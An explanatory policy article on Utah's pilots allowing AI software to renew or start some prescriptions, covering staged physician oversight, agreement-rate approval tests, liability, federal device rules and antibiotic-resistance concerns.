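A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption therefore relies on the doctor as the safeguard. A tool that hid how much weight it gave to people other than the patient might not meet that condition, and software that prescribes by itself is not exempt.

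Utah appears to have gone furthest towards letting software prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with state regulators to relax certain rules for one company for a limited time. The first prescribing pilot, run by Doctronic, covers only prescription renewals, mostly for chronic conditions. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports that Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, including antibiotics.

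A second company, Nolla Health, can already start patients on one antibiotic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its software may diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe approved skin treatments, including the antibiotic clindamycin, but not oral drugs. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription, although *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes this as prescribing "without a doctor". The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact once the software's decisions match physicians' at least 95% of the time and it has missed none of its mandatory stopping points across hundreds of cases. In the final stage, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%.

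These safeguards protect the person with acne. The software refers or turns away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, among others, and the company reports agreement rates, referrals and complaints. The state's listed measures do not include resistance. Since the main test is agreement with physicians, software that passes it will probably give future patients about as much weight as those physicians do. The harm from a skin cream may be small, but the same test would be a poor way to approve software that starts patients on oral antibiotics.

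Every prescription in the Utah pilots is issued under a human physician's licence, and the companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. Patients keep their usual right to sue. The software therefore has no legal duty of its own, although in the later stages the patient may receive a prescription before the named physician has seen it. In that case, the physician can answer for the rules the software follows, but not for a judgement about the individual patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, also preserves the right of a "third party" to seek a remedy for physical harm. This does little to help a stranger with a resistant infection, because it creates no new claims.

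Doctors have also objected to the renewal pilot. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions" and that a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Doctronic reports that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. At that rate, 20,000 renewals would include about 160 that a doctor would have decided differently, though the doctor would not always be right. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, but a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal, so that result is weak evidence of how safe the software would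 be alone.

Federal law is a separate obstacle because a state can waive only its own rules, says Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human physician issue such a prescription. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal programme. Utah's own agreements are therefore the main check on the software, and the state can end them at any time.
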